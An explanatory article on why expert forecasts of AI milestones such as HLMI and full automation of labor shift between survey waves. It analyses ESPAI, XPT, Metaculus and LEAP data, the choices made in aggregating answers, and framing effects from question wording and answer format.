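# Why expert AI forecasts change so much from year to year, and how far to trust them

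## How AI forecasts are collected and what reliability means

AI forecasts are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or of how likely it is to do so by a given year. Researchers have surveyed AI experts for forecasts since at least 2009, and forecasting tournaments, websites and individual analysts now publish them too. The largest repeated survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it among researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals.

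Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. By the summer of 2022, that date had moved one year earlier, to 2060. About fourteen months later, in October 2023, it had moved another thirteen years earlier, to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

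A revision is a change in the forecast for one milestone between two dates, and a wave is one round of a repeated survey. The 2022 and 2023 waves used nearly the same questions and drew on similar pools of researchers. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, so the experts may have learned something. Their answers may also be so imprecise that a thirteen-year revision means little.

### Reading a forecast as a curve

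Each of these dates comes from a curve that plots calendar years on the horizontal axis and the probability that the milestone will have happened by each year on the vertical axis. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Statisticians call it a cumulative distribution function and write it F(t), where t is the year. The median is the year when F(t) = 0.5, which is where the curve reaches 50% on the graph.

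The 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The respondents as a group thus gave HLMI a one-in-five chance of arriving within eight years and a one-in-five chance of taking more than 87 years. Because the 50% year alone shows neither of these chances, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends quoting two points on the curve.

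Each respondent gives three pairs of year and probability. Among 2023 survey respondents who were asked for years, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Someone who gave exactly those answers would be forecasting a 10% chance of HLMI by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, based on a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then average the curves at each year. For example, if three people's curves give probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80% for 2040, the combined forecast for 2040 is 40%.

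Averaging the dates would be misleading because a few extreme answers would dominate the result. Some respondents wrote "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. Adamczewski puts the mean of the answers for a 90% chance of HLMI at about 457,000 years.

The choice of method still affects the combined result. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two of a person's points but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that using a more flexible curve changes the result very little. Taking the median of the individual curves instead of their mean changes it a good deal, though Adamczewski has very low confidence that this is an improvement. Adamczewski gets a median year of 2073 from the same 2023 survey by making both changes and pooling HLMI with a related question about occupations.

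Some forecasts also carry a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The institute asked its panelists for the chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they would agree if that happened. The experts' median (middle) answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who held both views would give only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050. That person's overall median year would be the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. It would fall between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the panel's conditional forecast reaches 75%.

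### Two milestones and two question formats

A related ESPAI question concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL both concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. In all three waves, respondents put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, although one would expect the dates to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

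The two questions have different lead-ins. Grace and colleagues told people answering the HLMI question to assume that science continues without major disruption. People answering the FAOL question got no such instruction, and they first estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher could be automated.

ESPAI also asks every timing question in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the number of years for each. In the fixed-years format, they see three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and estimate the probability for each. The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50, an early mistake that the team kept so that the waves would stay comparable. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, get each format and keep it throughout.

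Either format yields three points on a curve, and a person with settled views would produce the same curve both ways. In practice, answers in the fixed-years format imply later dates. Survey waves that use this format are also harder to compare directly. "In ten years" meant 2032 to a respondent in 2022 and 2033 to one in 2023, so analysts need the whole curve to compare their answers for the same year.

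### Who makes the forecasts

ESPAI is a cross-sectional survey, meaning that AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave. For the 2022 wave, it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 answered. For 2023, it wrote to every author it could reach from six publication venues, about 20,000 people, and offered each $50. The 2,778 who replied were 15% of those with working addresses, and they took a median of roughly 16 minutes to complete the survey. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a guide to the survey's methods, mentions a further wave in 2024 whose results were still to come. Because the respondents differ from wave to wave, a change in ESPAI's forecasts can reflect changes in who answered as well as changes of mind.

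The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids that problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 with a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, policy researchers and experienced forecasters, and it also surveys members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from LEAP's first wave about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times form a matched panel, which means that each person's two answers can be compared. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that this design may help separate real updating from noise. It can do so only for repeated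 questions, and most LEAP waves cover a new subject.

Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most earned the name by forecasting geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon, and later research found that their advantage persisted over several years. It is much less clear whether that advantage extends to AI or to questions that resolve decades from now.

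*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams through a four-stage process, revising their numbers and writing out their reasons. The tournament awarded prizes for good arguments and used special scoring rules to reward careful forecasts about events too far in the future to check.

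The XPT superforecasters were more sceptical than the ESPAI respondents, even though their median year for "advanced AI" was 2060, the same as the ESPAI figure for HLMI that summer. The XPT milestone required a system to pass a two-hour Turing test and a few other trials, which is a much lower bar than doing every human task. The XPT experts gave 2046.

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts, which anyone can enter and later change. According to Grace and colleagues, its median forecast in 2023 was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2039, and in 2025 the median was 2031.

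Finally, some forecasters publish and update their own estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The Project defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a stronger milestone, the automation of AI research itself, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Updates like these list the reasons for each revision, which a survey average cannot do, but they represent the views of a handful of people.

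### Consistency, calibration and accuracy

People who call a forecast reliable may mean any of three things. One is consistency, which means that a person gives the same answer to equivalent questions and does not give contradictory answers to related ones. In a survey after the XPT, 78 superforecasters gave the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Hadshar reports a median of 3% for this happening by 2100 and 3.8% for it happening by 2070. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2070 cannot be higher. If all 78 had followed that rule, their medians would have too, so at least some of them contradicted themselves, even though the group was chosen for its skill with probabilities.

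A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten events would see exactly seven happen only about 27% of the time. HLMI will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can check calibration from HLMI forecasts alone. The evidence has to come from the same people's forecasts of nearer events.

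Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. For the forecaster above, the seven events that happened each contribute (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the other three each contribute (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, so this forecaster did only slightly better despite perfect calibration. A second forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the other three would score 0.01. These forecasts are far more useful, even though they are slightly miscalibrated because they were too cautious at both ends.

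None of these is the same as stability. Suppose a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 30% on Monday, 60% on Wednesday and 90% on Friday, and it rains. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.22, while a colleague who said 30% all week gets a worse 0.49. The first forecaster's estimate changed because the weather conditions changed, and 30% may have been right given Monday's evidence. But changing a forecast isn't good in itself. A forecaster who does so without new information is adding noise, and one whose revisions anybody could have predicted should have made them sooner.

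The steadiness of the ESPAI median year between 2016 and 2022 also doesn't show that it was correct. The predicted wait for HLMI still shortened, from 45 years in the first forecast to 38 in the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites earlier work on the opposite pattern, a historical tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whatever the year, so that the predicted date keeps moving later. The review leaves open whether the 2023 revision was a response to real progress or another instance of this tendency.

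Judging a revised forecast takes several checks, which work best in order. The first is to measure how far the forecast moved. The next is to consider what else could have produced the change, first the wording of the question, then a different set of respondents. If a real change of opinion remains, the next step is to trace it to AI releases and other news, and to test whether the forecasters moved too much or too little. The last check is to score their earlier forecasts against what happened. It then makes sense to decide how much weight a policy should put on the latest number.

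## Measuring how far the forecasts moved

The size of a revision depends on which milestone, probability and pair of survey waves are compared. For the first ESPAI wave, in May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The table compares that wave with the next two, using the figures in Grace and colleagues' later paper.

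| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, year of 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| HLMI, year of 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| FAOL, year of 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| FAOL, year of 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 32 narrow tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 waves | – | baseline | 1.0 year earlier on average (21 earlier, 11 later) |
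| 18 narrow tasks from the 2016 wave | baseline | – | 3 earlier, 15 later |

The 2016 counts include some answers that the team's later cleaning rules would have removed. The later paper's text gives 2136 for the 2016 FAOL forecast, but its table gives 2138, which matches the 122 years in the original results.

Between 2022 and 2023, experts moved their forecast 13 years earlier by the measure in the first row, 48 years earlier for FAOL, and two years earlier for the 10% date for HLMI. All three figures are equally correct summaries of the change. For the narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the average change was one year. Adamczewski found that the HLMI results have had much wider coverage than the FAOL results, so most readers have seen only the 13-year figure.

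Measuring from 2016 gives a different result again. By 2023, the 50% date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% date had moved two years later, and the dates for most of the narrow tasks had also moved later. The FAOL forecast first moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople to be automated later than respondents in 2016 had, but expected AI researchers to be automated earlier.

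Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the changes between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues checked this among respondents who had the fixed-probabilities format, using Yuen's test, which compares two averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends. The average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, but that estimate is very imprecise, with an interval of 13 to 62 years.

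The same test gives a weaker result for the narrow tasks, with only seven of the 32 showing a difference at the 5% level. Chance would produce one or two such results among 32 tests, and all seven forecasts moved earlier, so there probably was some general movement. The largest of these seven shifts was about six years, for the bestselling novel. The forecast for truck drivers did not move, while the one for AI researchers, which respondents expected to be much further off, moved by about 22 years.

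### From three answers to one median year

The dates in the table come from a three-step calculation, and a different choice at one of the steps can change a date by more than the shift in the experts' answers did.

The first step is to fit a gamma curve, with an adjustable shape k and scale θ, to each person's three answers. The probability that the event happens around year t is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). A larger θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and a larger k makes it start more slowly. A computer finds the k and θ that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities. For example, a person might give 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years is very close to these answers, reaching 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50.

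The second step averages all the curves at each year, and the third finds the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. This average preserves the forecasters' disagreement. Suppose three people each think the yearly chance of HLMI arriving, if it hasn't already, is constant (k = 1), but their median waits are 10, 40 and 200 years. Their average curve reaches 10% after 3.7 years, 50% after 36 years and 90% after about 350 years. The early part of the curve comes mostly from the first person's forecast and the late part almost entirely from the third's.

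In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues combined answers differently. They surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019 and fitted the same gamma curves, but then took the median k and the median θ separately and drew one curve from those two numbers. For the three people above, this gives the middle person's curve, which reaches 10% after 6 years, 50% after 40 and 90% after 133. The two methods give similar times for 50% but very different times for 10% and 90%.

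Much the same happens with real survey data. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method, the 50% date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2058, but the 10% date moved from 2025 to 2032. That seven-year shift is larger than any change in the 10% date between ESPAI waves, even though the answers were the same. The choice of method also affects forecasts for narrow tasks. The 2016 forecast for when an AI would write a bestselling book is 2049 if the respondents' curves are averaged, and 2059 if the median parameters are used.

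Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which median parameters gave more accurate forecasts. Medians also give a few extreme respondents less influence on the result. The team had planned to average the curves but later switched to medians. When they ran the planned method as a check, the 50% date for 2019 barely changed. However, the median k and the median θ may come from two different people, so the combined curve may not match anyone's view. It is also steeper than the average curve, which hides how much the respondents disagree. A weakness of both methods is that every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, even for people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive.

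Adamczewski's alternative, which takes the median of the curves at each year, has a similar effect to Zhang's. The median starts below the average and later overtakes it for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. These comparisons don't show which method is best, but measuring a revision only requires using the same method at both dates.

### Why the later milestone moves further

The size of a revision in years also depends on how steep the combined curve is. In 2023 the average curve for HLMI took 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, or about half a year per percentage point, and 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%, or about two years per point. Adamczewski's recalculation for FAOL gives 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843, which is about two years per point before the median and more than 24 years per point after it.

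The FAOL curve is so flat because the respondents fall into opposing groups. Adamczewski looked at the probabilities that individual curves give for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The median year of the average curve falls where these two groups roughly balance, and few respondents may see an even chance of FAOL by then. Slightly more sceptics in the next sample could move the date by decades. The date also depends on details of the calculation. Adamczewski's 2110 and the published 2116 come from the same data and the same general method, while both analyses give 2047 for HLMI.

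### How the surveys treat "never"

Between the waves, AI Impacts also changed how it handled the answer "never". In 2022 the team replaced it with the largest number of years any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100,000,000 years.

This should have had little effect on the 50% date for HLMI. If someone answers 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, a gamma curve through the first two points is practically at 100% by any very distant date. It misses the third answer by about 10 percentage points whether "never" is coded as 10,000 years or 100 million, so the best-fitting curve is almost the same. People who wrote "never" three times should contribute a curve that stays close to zero for this century under either rule. Grace and colleagues report that their 2023 analysis was insensitive to the number they chose. The effect of the 2022 rule is a little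 less certain, because the replacement value depended on how extreme the other answers were, and a value of only a few hundred years could pull some of the fitted curves earlier.

Two kinds of result are more exposed to the change of rule. The first is the simple average of the raw answers. In the 2023 data, the mean answer for a 10% chance of FAOL is about 508,000 years, although the median is 40. Comparing that mean with its 2022 counterpart would mostly measure the change of rule. The second is the far end of the combined curves, such as the year 2843 for an 80% chance of FAOL. The sceptics' curves determine the result there, and their position depends on the code for "never". The 50% date for FAOL is less exposed than these two results, but it deserves more caution than the HLMI date because it is about a century away and depends on how many people reject the idea altogether.

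### The 2019 survey and newer waves

The 2019 survey falls between the first two ESPAI waves, which were six years apart. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors and obtained usable HLMI forecasts from 289 of them. On the common method, the 50% date was 2058 in 2016 and 2060 in 2019. The two combined curves differ by no more than about four percentage points between 2019 and 2080, and the team found no statistically significant difference. Comparing the 2019 figure of 2060 with the published 2016 figure of 2061 would suggest that the forecast moved one year earlier, but on the common method it moved two years later.

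The milestones were also different. The 2019 question asked when machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target than HLMI as ESPAI defines it, so unchanged opinions should have produced an earlier date. The small shift toward later dates may therefore understate how far opinions moved. A separate group of 49 people from the 2016 survey, who got the original definition again, also moved their forecasts later. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own waves because of the rewording.

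Forecasts for narrow tasks can be hard to compare across surveys. Zhang's team found that forecasts for 13 of 18 tasks had moved earlier since 2016, with the one for writing a bestselling novel moving by about 25 years. They consider this notable because they asked a harder question. They asked when somebody would achieve the task and make the result public, whereas the 2016 question asked only when it would be feasible. Yet in the ESPAI comparison, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016. The two analyses combine answers by different methods, use somewhat different wording and rely on few people per task, with an average of about 36 forecasts each in 2019 and as few as 24 in 2016. Statistical tests on the 2019 changes also gave conflicting results. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that researchers became more optimistic about narrow tasks by 2019 and then changed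 their minds.

The latest published ESPAI wave is from October 2023. On 30 July 2025, Katja Grace replied to a forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since. A different survey of AI researchers made the news in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported its headline result, that more than half favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is an opinion about policy and gives no date to compare with 2047.

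### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus fills some of the gaps, but its early forecasts were volatile. Its median date for the first general AI system rose from about 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, then fell to 2036 by the spring of 2022. A survey taken at the start and end of that period would have shown a change of only about four years.

The median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in January 2025, but then moved later. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the February 2026 forecast gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, each two years later than a year before. The median wait from the date of the forecast grew from about six years to about seven.

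Joining all these numbers into one line is risky. 80,000 Hours describes the 2020 forecast as 50 years away, or around 2070, which contradicts 2032 if both refer to the same question at the same time. Metaculus has hosted more than one question about general AI. Commenters in 2022 described the question behind the early figures as four tasks that AI had almost solved, while the one behind the recent figures also requires robotic skills. The review also calls the 50-year figure a median in its text and a mean in its chart caption. A mean can be decades later than a median when some forecasters expect a very long wait. The safest comparison is between January 2025 and February 2026, because the source describes one question and reports the same two probabilities at both dates.

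Metaculus dates aren't directly comparable with ESPAI dates either. 80,000 Hours points out that a system could meet the recent Metaculus criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs, which would leave it far short of HLMI. The direction of a change is easier to compare than the date, but even the directions have differed. The Metaculus median moved much later between 2020 and 2021, during a longer period in which the ESPAI median barely changed.

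### Years away and calendar years

Survey reports sometimes give the wait for a milestone and sometimes the calendar year, and a forecast can stay the same by one measure while changing by the other. If experts say every year that HLMI is 40 years away, their predicted date moves one year later each year. A constant prediction of 2060 means that the wait shrinks by a year every year.

For HLMI, the period from 2016 to 2022 was close to the second case, since the date barely moved while the wait fell from 45 years to 37 or 38. AI Impacts described the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one. This is consistent with the one-year revision in the later paper, because six of those years had passed between the surveys. The remaining difference is too small to interpret, since the published dates for each forecast also vary. AI Impacts first calculated a wait of 36.6 years in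 2022 and gave the date as 2059, while the later paper gives 2060. The 2016 forecast has been published as 2061, as 2058 after Zhang's reanalysis, and as 2057 in a passage of the original paper that compares it with another survey.

The forecast wait for HLMI fell from about 37 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023, although only 14 months had passed. The wait for FAOL rose from 122 years in 2016 to 142 in 2022, then fell to 93 in 2023. The 2023 revision shortened both waits by about 35%. It is "13 years" for HLMI and "48 years" for FAOL because the FAOL wait was much longer to begin with.

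Forecasters can change their minds about HLMI without changing the date they predict. If someone thinks HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year, each year that passes without it should move their predicted date one year later, because the wait they predict stays the same. To keep the date at about 2060 for six years, they must have raised the yearly chance from about 1.5% to 1.8%. The calendar year is the right measure for a government planning for a particular decade, but the wait is a better measure of how fast forecasters think AI is progressing.

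### From a change in date to a change in probability

A change in a distant forecast date looks larger than the change in belief behind it. If a milestone has the same chance p of happening each year, the probability that it has not happened after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The median wait m is the number of years at which this probability equals one half, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/m).

The annual probability p is about 1.9% for a median wait of 37 years and about 2.8% for 24 years. The probability of HLMI within ten years therefore rises from 17% to 25%, an increase of eight percentage points, or roughly half. A respondent with the first view in 2022 and one with the second in 2023 would both think that HLMI will probably not arrive in the next decade. The increase is substantial, but it sounds much less dramatic than a forecast that moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

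The effect is stronger for FAOL. A fall in the median wait from 142 to 93 years raises the yearly chance from about 0.5% to 0.7% and the ten-year probability from about 5% to 7%. The date moved almost four times as far as it did for HLMI, but the ten-year probability moved less than a third as much. The median wait is roughly 0.69 divided by the yearly chance, so when that chance is small, a tiny change in it changes the wait a lot. Lowering a yearly chance from 5% to 4.9% adds a little over three months to the median wait, while lowering it from 1% to 0.9% adds almost eight years.

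The shift can also be measured by comparing the probabilities from the two surveys for the same year. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the 2022 median of 2060 implies a 37% chance by 2047. A straight line between the two published points for 2022, 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, gives 33%. For FAOL by 2116, the two calculations again give 37% and 33%. So the 2022 respondents as a group already gave each milestone about a one-in-three chance by the date that became the median a year later.

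The actual 2023 curve for HLMI at first rises almost as it would with a constant yearly chance, but it rises more slowly after the median. A constant chance with a median of 24 years would reach 10% after 3.7 years and 20% after 7.7, and the actual forecast reached them after about 4 and 8. The constant chance would reach 80% after 56 years, but the actual curve took 87, because by then the curves of respondents who expect HLMI soon are nearly flat and only the sceptics' curves are still rising. The 2022 curve started more slowly than a constant chance would, reaching 10% after seven years instead of less than six. Straight lines between the published points give a ten-year probability of about 14% in 2022 and 24% in 2023, so the near-term forecast probably rose by closer to ten percentage points than eight.

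## Checking whether the wording produced the answer

A revision shows a change of opinion only if respondents answered the same question both times. Small differences in a question can move AI forecasts by decades. The best evidence of this comes from ESPAI, in which AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its questions. The groups differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must be a framing effect, meaning one caused by how the question is asked.

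### Asking for years or for probabilities

In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues found that the first group's combined curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Pooling both groups gives 24 years, which produces the published date of 2047. The 17-year difference between the formats is larger than the 13-year revision between the 2022 and 2023 waves.

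The difference appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. According to Adamczewski, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. In the fixed-years format, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The same thing happens with nearer milestones. For the automation of retail salespeople, the median answer in the fixed-years format was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of the people in the fixed-probabilities format gave 2043 or an earlier date for a 50% chance.

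Earlier surveys show the same pattern. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that format affected the answers to all their prediction questions, and they saw the effect in their pilot studies too. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities format shortened the forecast wait by 57%, and format was the only significant predictor in a model that also included the respondents' backgrounds. In 2023, the wait was 50% shorter, at 17 years against 34.

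Nobody has established why the two formats produce different answers, but one plausible reason is that sceptics can express their view more easily in the fixed-years format, where 0% is an ordinary answer. In the fixed-probabilities format, they are asked how many years it will take to reach 90%, which presupposes that there is such a date, so they have to write in "never" or a very large number. People may also fit their answers to the options they are given, choosing low, middling and higher probabilities for three time spans, or short, medium and long waits for three probabilities.

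Some respondents may also misread the fixed-years format. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years, a 30% chance in the ten years after that and a 50% chance in the following twenty. The correct entries are 20%, 50% and 100%, because each should include the earlier periods. If the person enters 20%, 30% and 50% instead, their 50% date moves from 20 years away to 40. Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers from the 2023 data, about 3% of all timing answers, because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible. They also removed 117 answers that added up to 100% from people whose probabilities had fallen in another answer. People who misread the format but whose numbers always rose would have passed both checks. Their answers would make the fixed-years forecasts too late, though a large share of respondents would have to make this mistake to double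 the median wait.

It is also unclear which format is more accurate. The 2016 team found no clear guidance in earlier research and averaged the two. A later experiment by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gives one reason to prefer fixed probabilities. In a series of surveys, 1,147 people recruited online used both formats to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. People's accuracy in the first forecasting survey correlated at 0.58 with their accuracy in the last when they used fixed probabilities, but only at 0.26 when they used fixed values. The fixed-probabilities format is therefore better at identifying skilled forecasters, although some participants gave answers in an impossible order in that format too.

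This doesn't show that 17 years is a better estimate than 34. A format can rank forecasters consistently while shifting all their answers in the same direction, and the questions in the experiment resolved soon, unlike the HLMI question. The combined figure of 24 years is a compromise between two conflicting answers, and no evidence shows that the truth lies between them.

### Every task or every occupation

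The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. It was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, when the median forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the HLMI or FAOL question, so the gap between the answers doesn't come from different kinds of people answering each one. The answer format doesn't explain the gap either, because it appears in both formats. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of reaching the milestone gave median answers of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those asked for the probability of reaching it within 20 years gave medians of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

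Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they list some possible explanations. One is that people understand "task" and "occupation" differently. A task may sound short and well specified, while an occupation also involves deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for it. The forecasts for single jobs fit this explanation. In 2023 the combined forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the one for HLMI, even though a machine would have to be able to do surgery and AI research to count as HLMI. Respondents also expected AI to be able to do a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper about it before HLMI arrives, and so well before they expected it to replace an AI researcher.

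The main reason can't be a narrower version of this idea, in which people think of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. AI research involves little physical work, yet respondents expected it to be automated even later than surgery.

The second possible explanation is the instruction to assume that science continues without disruption, which only the HLMI group received. People in the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes. In the fixed-years format, the average probability for the next ten years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If disruption alone explained the difference, respondents would have to hold the extreme view that it will prevent roughly two-thirds of the cases in which full automation would otherwise arrive within a decade (1 − 6.0/18.3 = 0.67). That share should also grow over a longer period, since more could go wrong,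 but the 20-year averages of 34.7% and 12.3% give almost the same share, 65%. The instruction may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

The third candidate is the series of questions that came before FAOL. After the four jobs, respondents also named and dated an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Many chose jobs in computing, mathematics, science or medicine. They had therefore just thought about the hardest case they could come up with when they reached the FAOL question. Between 2022 and 2023, the average forecast for this last occupation moved about 32 years earlier in the fixed-probabilities format, close to the 37.5 years for FAOL. We would expect similar shifts if people based one answer on the other, but the 32-year estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 4.5 to 59 years), and people with consistent views would show the same pattern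 even if the order of the questions had no effect.

Existing data cannot separate the effect of the word "occupation" from the effect of the earlier questions, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had gone through the same series first. An analyst could run a partial test using the public, anonymised answers. AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of narrow tasks to forecast, so the analyst could check whether people who got harder tasks before the HLMI question gave later dates for HLMI. A proper test would need a new survey wave in which some people get the FAOL question without the job questions, and some get it with the instruction about disruption. Asking the same people about both milestones would also help.

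In ESPAI, respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they worked in it. Extending those rates in a straight line gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because half of all research areas could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

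### Estimates of very small probabilities

The largest known framing effect in this field is in forecasts of risk rather than dates. Alongside the XPT, its organisers surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, the graduates' median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The XPT's experts gave 6% and 3%, and its superforecasters gave 1% and 0.38%.

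In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the earlier figure of 2%, or 1 in 50.

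The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format at once, so it's impossible to tell which mattered more. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% when asked for a percentage, but odds of one in several million after reading about lightning and presidents, without either answer necessarily reflecting a settled belief.

The experts and superforecasters did not get the second version. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' knowledge and quantitative training may make them less susceptible to such effects. Their own survey included three differently worded questions about extinction, all answered in percentages, and each median was 5% or 10%. In another experiment in the 2023 survey, half of the people who answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw an additional example of such research, which had no detectable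 effect on their answers. Not every change of wording matters, but estimates of very small probabilities seem particularly sensitive to the scale on which people give them.

### LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

Wording can also cause trouble when somebody summarises the results. In its first wave, LEAP presented three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, although it was a predicted share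 of panelists.

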